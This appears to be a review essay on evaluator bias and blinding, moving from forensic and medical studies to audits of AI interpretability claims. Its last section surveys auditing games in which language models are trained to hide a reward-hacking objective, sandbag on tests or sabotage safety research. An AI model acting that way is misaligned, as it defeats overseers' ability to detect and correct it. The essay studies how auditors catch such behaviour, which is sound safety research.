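Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, varied the order in which professional death investigators received information. The 252 respondents, many of them medical examiners or forensic pathologists, judged four deaths, each from a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the account of the circumstances pointed to suicide for some respondents and homicide for others. They gave a verdict after each of the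 two sets of information.

The verdicts shifted far more when the circumstances came second (45.4%) than when the autopsy did (16.3%). Dror and colleagues conclude that people relied on the circumstances more than on the autopsy. Their table of results also allows a comparison that bears directly on staging, namely how many final verdicts agreed with the circumstances:

| Circumstances suggested | Circumstances first | Autopsy first |
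|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 59 of 132 (45%) | 94 of 138 (68%) |
| Homicide | 82 of 140 (59%) | 99 of 124 (80%) |

People who examined the physical evidence first, as linear sequential unmasking recommends, gave final verdicts that followed the circumstances more closely, perhaps because they gave the most weight to what they read last. Those who saw the circumstances first were much more likely to end with "undetermined", perhaps because the autopsy photographs made them less sure. Between a third and a little over half of the answers were missing in each group, so dropout could account for some of the difference.

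Following the story was not necessarily a mistake, because a photograph of a wound often can't show who fired the gun, and a pathologist has good reason to use other information. The researchers had also altered the circumstances to point toward one verdict or the other, so neither verdict was correct for all participants.

Staging guarantees that later information cannot affect the first judgement, but neither experiment gives reason to think that it also protects the last one. If the first judgement is the one that matters, researchers should analyse it separately and not replace it with a revised version.

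### Blinding in medicine

Medical researchers face this problem when they measure a test's accuracy. Suppose 100 people have a disease and 100 do not. Of the scans from people with the disease, 70 look abnormal, 10 look normal and 20 are ambiguous. Of the scans from healthy people, 80 look normal and 20 are ambiguous. A reader who doesn't know the diagnoses calls half of the ambiguous scans in each group abnormal, so she correctly identifies 80% of the people with the disease and 90% of the healthy people. If she knew the diagnoses, she could classify every ambiguous scan correctly and raise those figures to 90% and 100%, even though the scans would be no more informative.

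In 2011, Whiting and colleagues published QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests. One of its questions is whether readers interpreted the test without knowing the result of the reference standard, the procedure used to establish who has the disease. Another is whether those who applied the reference standard did so without knowing the test result.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the effect of breaking the second rule. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result among people with the disease by the odds among people without it. This ratio was 1.3 times as high in studies where people interpreted the reference standard knowing the test result, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.9. An increase of that size would matter, but the interval reaches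 down to 1.0, which would mean no effect.

Evidence from treatment trials seems to conflict. In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. In a 2013 review of outcomes scored on a scale, the exaggeration was 68%. But the much larger MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no clear average difference between blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses.

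Both results can be right, because the studies compared different things. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two sets of assessors within each trial, so the patients and treatment were the same and only the assessors' knowledge differed. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, and any differences in their patients, doses or quality could have hidden an effect of blinding. Trials that use two sets of assessors may also be the ones where judgement matters most, so the 36% may not apply to trials in general. MetaBLIND's estimates were imprecise, and an average near zero can include some trials with serious bias. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

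Rating an explanation is closer to the trials Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, because it relies on judgement and the rater often hopes that a method works. An assessor's hopes are less likely to affect a count of how many model outputs people predicted correctly.

### Answering before the AI does

A machine's output can bias people's judgements much as knowing about a confession can bias a fingerprint examiner's. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with those of three candidates. They judged a candidate to look more like the criminal when the software had supposedly given that candidate a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's output.

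*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs, including these three, with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates. In one design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to ask for the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait for it. Analysed together, these three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than simply showing them the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The main result combines all three designs, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from answering first.

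In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of order with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they considered its advice less useful. In signal detection terms, their lower agreement looks like a change in response bias, not in sensitivity.

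### The expectation that a first answer creates

The radiologists' reluctance points to a drawback of staging that matters particularly for explanations. An evaluator who writes down "positive, because of 'superb'" before she sees the highlights has an independent record of her own view, but she has also made explicit what Yang and colleagues think people compare explanations with. If the classifier relied on the length of the review, a faithful explanation will contradict something she has committed to in writing. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to stick to it in their final one.

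An evaluator would probably form an expectation while reading the review even if she wrote nothing down. But what she writes down may matter. Listing the words she considers important gives her an explanation that competes with the one she is judging, whereas predicting the model's output doesn't require her to say why the model would give it. An evaluation that needs her prediction can therefore ask for it and her confidence, but not her reasons. She can then see the explanation and predict again before learning the model's output and, finally, the right answer. She should rate the explanation before she learns the right answer, because hindsight could make an error look obvious.

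Researchers can measure how committing to a first prediction affects evaluators' ratings by asking only half of them to make one, then showing both halves the same real and sham explanations. If committing makes evaluators equally harsher on both kinds, it has changed their standards. If it mainly lowers their ratings of faithful explanations that conflict with their first prediction, the safeguard has introduced its own bias, and different evaluators should make the first predictions and rate the explanations.

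## Audits of claims about a model's internals

A rater can compare an explanation of one output with the output itself, but claims about a model's internal parts are harder to check against anything she can see. For example, a researcher may claim that a unit detects praise, or that a circuit (a set of components that perform a task together) determines which name should complete a sentence.

### How a component gets its name

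To label a unit, researchers usually run thousands of texts or pictures through the model, collect the few that activate the unit most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person or a language model writes a short description, and raters check whether the top examples fit it. To study a circuit, researchers find the components that affect the model's performance on a chosen task. They then look at which words each component draws on, or replace its output with the output it produces for a different sentence and see how the model's answer changes.

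People's expectations can affect how they test a model's components, describe them, and judge those descriptions. A researcher who studies how a model completes names will test components on sentences containing names. She will probably describe what she sees with a concept she already has a word for, and colleagues who know the task will be inclined to approve a description that gives the component a sensible role in it.

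In one published circuit, researchers labelled a component of the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws on the word, or part of a word, just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the component on 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them, so the label has some support but doesn't explain most of the cases.

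Raters who see only the top examples can't discover this kind of failure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets is active for the dogs and the cat. The table scores four descriptions of it:

| Description | Active pictures that fit (%) | Fitting pictures that are active (%) | Overlap (%) |
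|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| Cat | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Pet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Raters who see only the active pictures can measure only the share of them that a description fits, and "animal" scores as well as "pet" on that measure. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and are active, divided by the number that do at least one of these, and only "pet" gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad, which should lower their scores. Only five methods passed, including overlap and the ordinary correlation coefficient. They also say that researchers should not test a description on the same data they used to write it.

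### Explanations of random networks

If a method explains what a model has learned, its explanations should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat-maps this way. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, either throughout the model or one layer at a time, and compared the heat-maps before and after. In a second test, they compared heat-maps from a model trained on the true labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

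The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Raters could easily miss this, because a map that traces the edges of a dog looks sensible to anyone who can see the dog, regardless of what the model relied on.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat-maps changed greatly when the weights were random, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that used the weights only to pick an arbitrary region would also produce very different maps.

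Later work found similar problems with methods that look inside a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and finds internal activity that correlates with sentiment.

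The paper calls this the easy case, because the analysis makes many comparisons and a standard statistical correction removes the false findings. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than a random network would give. For example, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read sentiment from a model's activations. A probe can succeed on a random network because the activations still carry information about the words. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a random network and using that result, instead of chance, as the baseline.

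Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to break a model's activity into parts that people can name. Each is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many "latents", only a few of which are active at once. A language model then describes each latent from the texts that activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion weights and on randomised copies of them. They scored each description by marking words in a text and asking another language model whether the marks were in the right places for that latent.

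The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the gap between the versions was wider for small models. A control that used new random numbers to represent a word each time the word appeared scored near chance.

The descriptions of the random networks may well have been true. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so one of its latents can respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent is active, but not that the latent reflects anything the model learned in training.

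Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did about as well at editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, the baseline that nearly matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability was only partly random. Each of its directions could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was initially orthogonal to and stay within that limit, which leaves room for real learning.

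Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

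### Knowledge of the input that passes for knowledge of the model

Some newer methods translate a target model's activations into text by giving them to a second language model, called the verbaliser, which answers questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025; published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether these answers reveal anything about the target model. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a verbaliser that has had no special training, and LIT, which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

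In a typical test item, the target reads a text about the United States and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. A verbaliser that already knows the currency can answer without learning anything about the target. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the verbaliser received only the text that the target had read, without any activations. With the language model Llama 3.1, this baseline and LIT both averaged 64% across six sets of questions, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With another model, Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

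The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most sets of questions. So even a verbaliser that uses the activations may only be recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target facts about people who don't exist. In the first version, each person's country, favourite food and so on matched what the name would suggest. In the second, the researchers shuffled these facts between people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the facts. The table shows how often the verbaliser named the right country:

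| Facts taught to the target | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the name | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT's accuracy fell sharply once the name no longer revealed the country, so its 72% is not good evidence that it reads the target's knowledge. When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

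The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a verbaliser that was never trained on a made-up country may be unable to name it, even if the activations contain the information. In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up facts, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. The two methods gave the made-up answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to come from the verbaliser, because the target was never trained on the made-up facts.

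An auditor who has read the prompt can mistake a description's relevance to the prompt for evidence that it is accurate. If the prompt mentions Paris, for example, she will approve a description of the model as representing France because France is relevant. A text-only baseline shows how good a description can be without access to the model. If descriptions based on activations do no better, the test gives no evidence that the method reads the model's internals, though it doesn't show that the method can't.

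### Agents that may remember the answer

AI agents can now run the experiments needed to label a circuit. Haklay and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its descriptions with those human researchers had published for six circuits. GPT-5 judged the comparison by matching each of the agent's descriptions to one from the original paper. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

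The best known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the components by position and explained what each one did, without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent's work gave no hint that the model might remember it, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and made mistakes in its descriptions. Claude could also guess a mechanism much like the published one for another circuit, which it did not appear to remember.

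The researchers tested whether the agent was using its experiments by mixing the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at lower levels of noise but fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix. They reasonably conclude that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, but the agent may have used the results to match remembered roles to components. Only a test on an unpublished circuit could show whether it can work out the roles for itself.

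Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, human experts' groups were more coherent than random groups in all five circuits tested. However, the test doesn't check whether a group is named correctly, because the result of a swap doesn't depend on what researchers call the components.

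### Grading agents when the circuit is known

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small, purpose-built models to reduce the risk that the agents would answer from memory. Each model performs a simple task, such as reporting what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The models come from short computer programs, so the researchers could work out what each of the models' 163 components does. The researchers left out the circuit for completing names in case the agents remembered it.

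The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the idea by interfering with the component. It then describes each component and the task as a whole. The table shows the agent's results with four language models. The description score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column is for a version without the tests.

| Language model | Description score | Tasks identified (%) | Tasks identified without tests (%) |
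|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83 | 69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 | 25 | 24 |

Two AI judges produced these scores, and two graduate students in computer science checked a sample. The students did not know which language model had written an answer, but they saw a summary of the true task and, before rating each component's description, the component's true role. This is the right arrangement for marking descriptions against an answer key, because graders need the key but do not need to know which model wrote the answer. On a sample covering all four models, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.83 for descriptions of components and 0.96 for descriptions of tasks.

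Their ratings can't show whether someone could tell a good description from a bad one without the key, as an auditor of an ordinary model must. The ratings also don't show whether the descriptions would help anyone predict what a component will do next.

Other questions did not require the key. For example, the students rated whether each proposed experiment would test the agent's idea, regardless of whether the idea was right. They had already seen the task summary, and their agreement was only 0.37. The question may just be difficult, but belief bias may have made it harder.

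One of the researchers, who could see the components' true roles, also rated whether the agent's ideas followed from its observations. For three of the four language models, 16 of 17 ideas received full marks. Knowing the true roles can make a correct idea look better supported than it is. Hiding them would have taken little effort and ruled out this bias.

Identifying the task is also weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit. Khan and colleagues' agent saw examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and was told to trust these over its findings about the components if the two conflicted. They also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it interfered with a component in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

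In another test, the agents described what ten components of Llama 3, an ordinary language model, did as it added three numbers. The researchers chose four of these components because they looked important but had little effect on the answer. Claude described eight of the ten correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one, although Gemini had identified the most tasks on the purpose-built models. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the three agents reliably, but Gemini's fall from first to last is a reason not to choose an agent by how well it identifies tasks.

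### Functions with a known rule

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by starting with a known rule and asking an agent to discover it. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) generated more than 2,000 functions that imitate what parts of a network might do. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Another gives high values to words connected with road transport. The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function.

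An AI judge tests a description of the function in words, using a form of forward simulation. It sees three input–output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the one that fits the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The judge repeats this for ten sets of pairs, which include exceptions such as Peru, so a description that says only "gives the capital" should lose marks.

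The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is mainly of historical interest, but the results show that scores depend heavily on the test. For functions that rearrange or replace letters, GPT-4 scored 82% when the judge picked from three pairs, but only 23% when the agent had to write code that reproduced the outputs exactly. A description can rule out two unrelated alternatives and still be wrong in its details.

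FIND's functions stand alone, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would find the right component in a real network or work out how it affects the others. The instructions for numerical functions also included a warning that part of the range might behave differently, which an auditor of a real component doesn't get.

### A blind test of one description

Suppose a researcher says that a unit in the film-review classifier detects praise. An auditor could test the claim as follows:

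1. The researcher writes down a final description, "active when a text praises something", and lists the texts she used to arrive at it.
2. The auditor chooses new texts. Some are a random sample, and others separate praise from things that often come with it, such as adjectives.
3. The auditor adds sham descriptions, taken from other units in the same layer and just as specific and sensible.
4. Evaluators who don't know what the model does each receive one description, real or sham, and predict whether the unit will be active for each text.
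5. The auditor compares their predictions with the recorded activations and asks the evaluators to guess whether their description was real.
6. She then reveals the task, and the evaluators make predictions for a second, similar set of texts.

Imagine that the chosen texts include 50 of each of these kinds:

| Kind of text | Example | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Praise with an adjective | "A superb film" | 48 of 50 |
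| Praise without an adjective | "I loved it" | 4 of 50 |
| Adjective without praise | "A long film" | 45 of 50 |
| Neither | "He drove home" | 3 of 50 |

If the auditor had used only praise with adjectives, the description would have looked 96% accurate. Across all 200 texts, the unit is active for 52% of those that contain praise and 48% of those that don't. Because half of the texts contain praise and the unit is active for half of all 200, the correlation between praise and activity is the difference between these rates, 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. A sham description might score as high. The description "active when a text contains an adjective" would score 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, but the auditor thought of it after seeing these results, so she would have to test it on fresh texts.

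*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers mislabelled about 13% of pictures. Random errors at that rate would reduce the correlation of 0.86 to about 0.64. Such errors distort results far more when a concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker would correctly label 87 of them "lizard" but would also give that label to about 1,287 other pictures. Even if three workers independently label a picture "lizard", Bayes' rule gives only a 75% chance that it shows one.

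The researchers therefore combine several workers' answers with Bayes' rule. They also show workers more of the pictures that are likely to matter, then reweight the results to keep this choice from distorting the estimate. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. One version takes its starting probabilities from another AI model, so that model's predictions influence the labels. An auditor who wants independent human judgements should give every picture the same starting probability.

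Revealing the task after evaluators have made blinded predictions shows how much their own knowledge contributes. A vague description such as "evaluative tone" gives blinded evaluators little to work with, but once they know that the model classifies film reviews, they can guess the rest. If their predictions improve after the reveal, the auditor should attribute the improvement to their knowledge of the task and use the earlier score to measure the description.

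The auditor can run the same test on a copy of the classifier with random weights, to see whether descriptions of its units predict just as well. She also needs to switch off the original unit and see whether any labels change, because a unit can respond reliably to adjectives without affecting the classifier's output.

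## Audits and red-teaming for hidden flaws

The auditor of the film-review unit had a specific claim to test. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw in a whole model has to decide what to test, and she can't easily tell whether she has missed anything, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws.

Researchers use an auditing game to avoid relying on evaluators' expectations about the correct answer. A red team trains a flaw into a model and records what it is. A blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is, and a judge compares the blue team's report with the record.

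### Games in which the flaw is certain

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams detected the objective.

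The teams knew the model had a flaw, but not what it was. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, describe the game's model as "misaligned in an unknown way", and contrast this with their own problem, where nobody knows whether a model is misaligned. The game did not include a model without a planted flaw, so it could not show whether the teams would have recognised one.

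People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start fresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as Wason's participants did with "goes up by two". Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

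AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, made by training each of 14 planted behaviours into a model in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering the user and inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent questions a model and submits up to ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and it succeeds if an AI judge decides that any of them captures it. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some models but did less well than the best text-based ones.

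All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions repeat that "there IS a specific quirk". They also encourage it to finish with close to ten candidate quirks. A long list makes sense when the aim is to collect leads, but a successful report may contain nine wrong guesses. An agent with the same instructions would probably report several flaws in a model with no planted behaviour.

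The scoring also allows an auditor to succeed without investigating the model. Someone who knew the 14 published behaviours could submit the same ten for every model and be right 71% of the time (10 ÷ 14). The agent did not have the list, but future agents may have read it in training. Researchers could score such a fixed list of ten as a baseline, just as Li and colleagues scored answers based on the text alone.

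*Distill to Detect* (2026) gave the AuditBench agent a weaker expectation, telling it only that the model "may contain" a hidden behaviour. However, the agent was also looking for some kind of preference, which made an answer such as "preference for owls" easier to reach.

Other information can mislead an auditor. In one AuditBench condition, the agent could read summaries of earlier automated conversations with the model, which had largely tested for high-stakes sabotage. In runs where the agent used the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Overall success fell to 30.9%.

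Knowing the flaw may also have distorted the researchers' choice of tools. To save time during development, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI judge read a tool's output with a description of the planted behaviour, then decide whether the output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. Loewenstein and colleagues' students did badly at a similar task when they had seen the answer to the picture puzzle. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that agents used the tools too little, got distracted by noise, or failed to think of the right hypothesis. The judge may also have seen clues that were obvious only to someone who knew the answer.

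### Recognising a trigger and discovering one

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws in an image classifier. Each was a trigger that made the classifier give a particular wrong label. For example, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make it label the photograph "cicada". The triggers were ordinary objects like the fork, small patches added to the picture, or visual styles such as wood grain.

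Nine methods produced pictures that were supposed to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 47% of the time with the best method and 49% when shown the pictures from all nine. With the best single method, they were right about 80% of the time when the trigger was an object, 50% when it was a patch and 12% when it was a style.

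Showing the right answer on the screen makes this a test of recognition. A blurry picture with a few prongs may be enough for someone to pick "fork" from eight options, but not enough to make them think of a fork unprompted. Auditors of an ordinary model have no list of options.

A later contest came closer to an open search for flaws. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), teams of specialists tried to identify four undisclosed triggers using any method they liked. The five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right, and two entries found all four triggers. The search was still not fully open, because entrants knew that the triggers were ordinary objects and apparently also knew which wrong label each one produced.

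The specialists had more skill than the ordinary participants and could investigate the classifier themselves, so the two groups' similar scores (75% for specialists, 80% for ordinary participants on objects) don't show that discovery is as easy as recognition. For a fair comparison, researchers could show one group the pictures, ask them to write down what they think the trigger is, and only then reveal the eight options.

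One entry guessed that boxing gloves triggered the label "punching bag", but the real trigger was a potted plant. Most people would expect boxing gloves, and an ordinary classifier might well associate them with punching bags too. Both entries that found all four triggers compared the flawed classifier with a clean one, which helps to rule out such associations. Two entries are too few to show that this comparison explains their success.

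### Looking for a flaw that may not be there

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a blue team five models. The red team had trained two of them to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and the other three were clean. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and 80 on a second, in which it could also retrain the models. These are the probabilities it gave that each model was flawed:

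| Model | Truth | First phase (%) | Second phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Flawed | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Flawed | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Clean | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Clean | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Clean | 95 | 95 |

In the first phase, the team classified only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit to deploy. It misjudged Yew, which was a copy of its small trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious. Similarly, an AI agent that analysed Baobab's answers to a science test treated the score of 49.9% as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%.

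The red team had given Baobab and Maple odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In an easier trial game, where the models had no such habits, the blue team raised no false alarms. The scoring may have made matters worse, since to win, the team had to assign every flawed model at least a 90% probability of being flawed and every clean one at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet these thresholds.

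An easier audit went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and added two clean models. A researcher had two hours to study the results of an automated audit and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The automated summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The result is encouraging, but random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five models correctly.

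Neither experiment varied how common the auditors thought flaws were. Psychologists have done this with visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of luggage. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 40% when only a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity hardly changed (2.3 and 2.4), while the bias towards answering "absent" rose from 0.9 to 1.5.

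*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect.

Researchers disagree about how the rarity of targets affects searches. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rare targets led to more misses, but the number of false alarms did not change, perhaps because there were already few. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people miss rare targets because their attention drifts. If so, asking auditors to be more suspicious may help less than giving them breaks. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* adds that expectations from instructions and from experience can affect searches differently. An auditor told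 to expect flaws in half of the models may therefore behave differently after auditing ten clean ones in a row.

Finding a weapon in a picture takes seconds and an audit takes hours or days, so the sizes of these effects won't transfer to audits, but their direction probably will. Auditors who pursue weak evidence because they know a model has a flaw may dismiss similar evidence in ordinary models, most of which they expect to be sound. Their success rate in a game where the model is guaranteed to have a flaw could therefore overstate how many flaws they would catch in practice.

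### Why a success rate needs clean models

In this example with invented numbers, auditors try each of two methods on 100 flawed and 100 clean models, then use it on 1,000 new models, 20 of which are flawed.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged in the trial | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Clean models flagged in the trial | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 1.9 |
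| Flawed models flagged among the 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Clean models flagged among the 1,000 | 686 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Flags that are correct | 2% | 20% |

A would rank first in a game with only flawed models, because it catches 80% of them and B catches 60%. But A flags clean models almost as often as flawed ones, and only about one in 44 of its flags is correct. B might still be the wrong choice if missing a flaw would be catastrophic, because it misses eight of the 20 flawed models. Researchers need both the detection rate and the false-positive rate to choose between them, and a game without clean models measures only the detection rate.

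Egler and colleagues tested an AI agent on eight harmful and five harmless versions of commercial language models. The agent audited each version 20 times, examining the model and the data used to retrain it, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, it had a detection rate of 56.2% for harmful versions when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless versions.

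Without the tool for running code, the detection rate was only 4.2% at the same 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, the agent did about equally well with the tool (60.1%) and without it (59.5%). Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm, and one or two unusual audits could account for most of the tool's apparent benefit. These 100 audits also covered only five models. Some of the false alarms may have been partly justified, because harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

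Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked 25 people to audit records of research projects rather than models. The auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. After 90 minutes, their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. A threshold of 54% would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and falsely flagged 31% of the honest ones. Auditors fully identified a specific act of sabotage in only 17% of opportunities. Some of the latest AI models did better on average, although the differences were uncertain.

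Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags at a 50% threshold would be correct. The calculation assumes that auditors would behave the same way when sabotage was rare. Research on visual search suggests that they would instead raise fewer false alarms and miss more sabotage.

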